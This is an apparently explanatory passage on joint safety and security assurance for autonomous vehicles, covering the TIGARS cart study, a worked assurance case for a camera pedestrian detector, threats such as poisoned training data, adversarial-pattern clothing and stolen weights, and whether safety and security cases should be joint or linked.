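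One entry covers a camera that sends no image. The team listed hardware failure and tampering with the lens as causes, and unnecessary emergency stops as the hazard. The lidar and pre-test checks already gave some protection. The team recommended adding checks that the camera feed is live and that the image quality is good enough.

The study assumed sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge of the vehicle because, as Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher explain in *Impact of security on safety*, anyone could buy the vehicle once it was on sale, study it and practise attacks on it. The assumption is also sensible for the pedestrian detector, since its weights are in every car.

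The team found that an attacker who could change the inputs or outputs at the three interfaces with machine learning components would be a credible threat, and recommended extra alarms and monitoring. Ordinary software was also vulnerable. An attacker could use false data to make the speed planner drive the cart into an obstacle that the lidar had detected, or stop it in the middle of a junction.

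These findings show where attacks could cause harm, but the team didn't test how difficult the attacks would be. The recommended checks also suit some attacks better than others. An image quality check could detect paint on the lens, but it would probably miss a patterned coat, because a camera photographs that coat as clearly as any other. The project listed training data and open-source models as supply chain issues to consider later.

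The team recommends that other developers decide early whether security can realistically be added after the vehicle works, and that they repeat the hazard analysis when a safety-related component changes or new information about threats appears. It also recommends following PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects vehicle safety, or at least the parts that suit the project. Adelard, the company behind much of the study, had also developed that code, so the study was not an independent test of it. Even so, the team expected the industry to find the code challenging.

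The cart was a research vehicle. Its developers had not built it to automotive standards and had given security only preliminary attention. The team carried out only one of the seven steps in its own risk assessment process. A production car would probably be better protected against intruders, but it would also have more software and more suppliers to examine.

### A full case for the pedestrian detector

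Suppose a carmaker develops a detector like SMIRK for sale. A contractor supplies 100,000 labelled street images for training and a separate set for testing. The car also has a radar that can trigger the brakes on its own. The 7% limit and the 3.4% miss rate below come from SMIRK, and the other figures are invented. The safety-only case looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Camera: the detector misses a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of images | It missed 3.4% in the final test |
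| Test data: the test images represent the roads and have correct labels | The contractor's quality records |
| Radar: the radar covers most of the camera's misses | It missed 5% of pedestrians on a test track |
| Same model: cars on the road run the model that the engineers tested | The factory's build records |

If the camera and radar fail independently, both miss a pedestrian $0.034\times0.05 = 0.17\%$ of the time, or about once in 600 images. The carmaker argues that this rate makes the car acceptably safe in the conditions it was designed for.

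An employee of the contractor poisons the dataset by copying Ma and colleagues' T-shirt attack, leaving people who wear the T-shirt unlabelled in both the training and the test images. The claim about the test data is now false, so the 3.4% figure no longer supports the claim about the camera for anyone wearing the T-shirt.

The carmaker can hire a second company to collect and label a new test set, and have it recheck a random sample of the training images. If a share $f$ of the images is poisoned and a reviewer recognises a share $s$ of those, the number of images needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

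$$n\approx\frac{3}{f\,s}$$

If 100 of 100,000 images are poisoned and a reviewer recognises 80% of the poisoned ones, $n$ is about 3,750. At 30 seconds an image, the review takes 31 hours, which is a small amount of work for a carmaker.

However, fewer poisoned images might be enough. The engineers can test this by poisoning copies of their detector with 25, 50 and 100 images and checking whether the T-shirt hides its wearer. If 25 are enough, the reviewer has to check about 15,000 images. Finding no poisoned images would then be good evidence against this attack, but an attacker might have a method that needs fewer images or use images whose labels are correct. Signed hashes of the checked images would show whether anyone changed them later.

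An insider could also leave the data alone and replace the weights file after the final test. This would make the "same model" claim false, and factory records might not reveal it. The test engineers should therefore sign a hash of the file they tested, and each car should run only a file that matches the hash. The carmaker must then protect the signing key and the software that checks for a match.

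A pedestrian wears a coat with a pattern that hides people from the camera. The camera claim remains true because such coats are too rare to affect the average. But the calculation that combines the camera with the radar fails, because the camera misses this pedestrian every time. The car therefore misses the pedestrian whenever the radar does, which is 5% of the time, or about 30 times the rate in the safety case. The wearer may know nothing about the attack if someone else designed and sold the coat.

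The carmaker needs a separate claim about attackers, with its own threat model. It could hire experts to design and print patterns, test them at different distances and in different light, and record the hours they spend. Suppose they work for 500 hours without success. If every hour has the same chance of success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about one per 167 hours. A similar team might succeed after about four weeks of full-time work, so even an expensive test provides fairly weak evidence.

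The radar needs a test of this kind too, because some materials might hide a person from both sensors. SMIRK's input filter is another possible weakness, because it might reject an image if the person's coat looks strange enough. The engineers could test the filter on unusual clothing, or make the car slow down when the filter rejects an image, though the second option would cause more unnecessary braking.

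**Stolen weights.** Someone takes a car apart and copies the weights file. The theft doesn't make any of the four original claims false, since the detector is as accurate as before. But the 500 hours of failed attacks are now poor evidence, because the experts didn't have the weights.

The carmaker should therefore repeat the test with experts who have the weights. If they succeed within 20 hours, the earlier result depended mostly on secrecy. The carmaker could encrypt the weights and pay a laboratory to try to extract them. But the car might stay in use for 15 years, and one theft would help attackers against every car with the same weights. It is safer to assume that theft will happen and judge the car by what the radar can do alone.

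This leaves the carmaker with two claims instead of one. In ordinary use, the car misses a pedestrian in about 0.17% of images. If an attacker defeats the camera but not the radar, it misses a pedestrian in 5%. The carmaker can't combine these into one rate because it doesn't know how often attacks will occur. A regulator would have to decide whether 5% is acceptable during an attack, and how soon the carmaker must review the assurance case.

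### When safety and security measures conflict

Security engineers want to patch a known weakness immediately, while safety engineers want to check first that the patch does no harm. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, and a month of testing would cut this to 0.1%. If an attack would do about as much harm as the fault, testing is worthwhile only when the chance of a serious attack during that month is below 0.9%. That could be a reasonable assumption for a weakness known only to the manufacturer, but not for one whose details are on the internet.

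Repeating the full analysis after every patch may not be possible, because several major security patches can arrive in less time than the analysis takes (Johnson and Kelly, 2019, *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*). Bloomfield and colleagues (2017) recommend that a system's security should not depend on anything that is hard to change. A carmaker might keep the wireless software separate from the brakes, so that a patch to one leaves most of the evidence about the other intact. Such separation is harder for the detector because retraining can change any of its weights.

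Safe shutdown creates a different conflict. When Triton's bugs disturbed the plant's controllers, shutting down was the right response. But if a system always stops when something looks wrong, an attacker can stop it by making something look wrong. The TIGARS cart had this weakness even without an attacker, because one false brake signal made it stop completely.

The TIGARS team proposed that the cart brake only after several brake signals in a row. This would prevent many accidental stops but delay the necessary ones. At ten frames a second, waiting for three consecutive signals adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost four metres. Like majority voting, this rule also fails against an object that triggers a brake signal in every frame.

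The radar in the worked case involves the same trade-off. It protects a pedestrian whom the camera misses, but it also lets an attacker stop the car with something that fools only the radar. The IET's code warns that redundant parts may simply give attackers more to attack. A carmaker could let the radar alone slow the car and require the camera to detect an obstacle too before a full stop, but this would weaken the protection for a pedestrian in a patterned coat.

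Engineers can agree in advance when safety or security takes priority. Bloomfield and colleagues' 2017 paper describes a policy based on the level of security threat and the seriousness of the safety problem. When the threat is high and the plant is running normally, tighter access may be worth the inconvenience. In a safety emergency with little threat, staff may need to relax security. If both are serious, the right choice is much less certain, and staff may need a manual security override, which an attacker might try to use.

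Openness also helps both assessors and attackers. Johnson and Kelly warn that a clear safety argument can serve as a blueprint of a system's weaknesses. Attackers do look for such information. According to the FBI, the people behind the Triton malware broke back into a file server after the August 2017 attack to learn how the plant had responded.

A manufacturer can show sensitive details only to an assessor, and it can also build a case that depends less on secrecy. If the carmaker already assumes that attackers have the weights, publishing how it tested the detector reveals less that they could use.

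### One joint case or two linked cases

In a joint case, safety and security claims support the same top claim, as in Bloomfield and colleagues' device example. An assessor can use one document to follow an attack from a supplier's computer to an injured pedestrian. A company may also avoid paying twice for similar work, and it is more likely to find conflicts before they force a redesign. The UK's National Protective Security Authority publishes a set of guides to this kind of case.

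Johnson and Kelly prefer to let the two teams work separately and exchange information at agreed points. Their Safety-Security Assurance Framework gives both arguments a similar structure. Engineers must define security requirements, preserve their meaning when breaking them down, show that the software meets them, and deal with vulnerabilities that the software introduces. The confidence they need depends on how much the software contributes to the overall risk.

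The framework also includes links between the two sets of documents. For the pedestrian detector, the security team might record that designing a working pattern takes an expert several months. If somebody then posts a printable pattern online, the security team updates that record. Because the record is linked to the safety team's claim about missed pedestrians, the safety team knows to review that claim, even though its own test results haven't changed.

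Johnson and Kelly's main argument for separation is practical. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams and can't attend every meeting. People who make decisions outside their own field may also be too confident. Methods that unite the fields have also had problems. When researchers applied STPA-Sec, a method based on Young and Leveson's ideas, to a real automotive case, they found it most useful early in design but insufficient by itself. Another method brings both teams together for structured brainstorming, which takes a lot of time and assumes that all participants are competent.

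Linking separate safety and security cases fails if nobody creates the right links. A system with 50 hazards and 200 known vulnerabilities has 10,000 possible pairs, and someone has to decide which of them matter. The safety and security teams could easily overlook a coat whose pattern confuses the system if each thinks the problem is the other's responsibility. A joint case makes such gaps easier to see, but it may become so large that few people can review it, and every security patch could mean reviewing the safety argument again.

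The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of engineers, chose Johnson and Kelly's framework for its 2025 guidance, *Through-Life Co-Assurance of System Safety & Cyber Security*. The guidance was meant to fill a gap, since existing standards called for the two fields to interact but had little on how to structure a combined argument. Safety and security teams keep their own activities but align them over the life of the system to produce a single "co-assurance case". Whether one team or two should do the work, and how often they should compare results, therefore matters more than the number of documents.

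The guidance also leaves some of the hardest decisions for later. According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, a page last updated around summer 2025, the club was still developing advice on evaluating risks and on trade-offs between safety and security, and its work on shared terminology was on hold. A carmaker could therefore use the guidance to arrange when its teams meet, but would get less help deciding whether to release an urgent patch before safety testing is complete.

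The IET's code takes a similar position to the club's. It recommends that the two disciplines work together within systems engineering but does not recommend merging them completely. This agreement is some evidence for the position, since engineers from many industries contributed to the code, but it rests on professional judgement rather than a comparison of results.

There is very little field evidence that either approach works better. Johnson partially evaluated the linked framework through case studies and found that it had "some utility" for describing how the two fields relate and identifying organisational gaps. Bloomfield and colleagues' 2013 device case was only an outline, and TIGARS tested one part of the process on one prototype. A UK government advisory, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025), reported that there were still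 no model examples of integrating safety and human factors work with the government's "Secure by Design" approach.

None of these studies compared joint and linked cases on the same system, or counted the accidents and breaches that followed. A useful trial would give two sets of teams the same car with the same planted weaknesses, then record which weaknesses each set found and how long the work took. It would also need to run through several years of patches, because Johnson and Kelly expect separate teams to be most useful when safety and security evidence change at different speeds.
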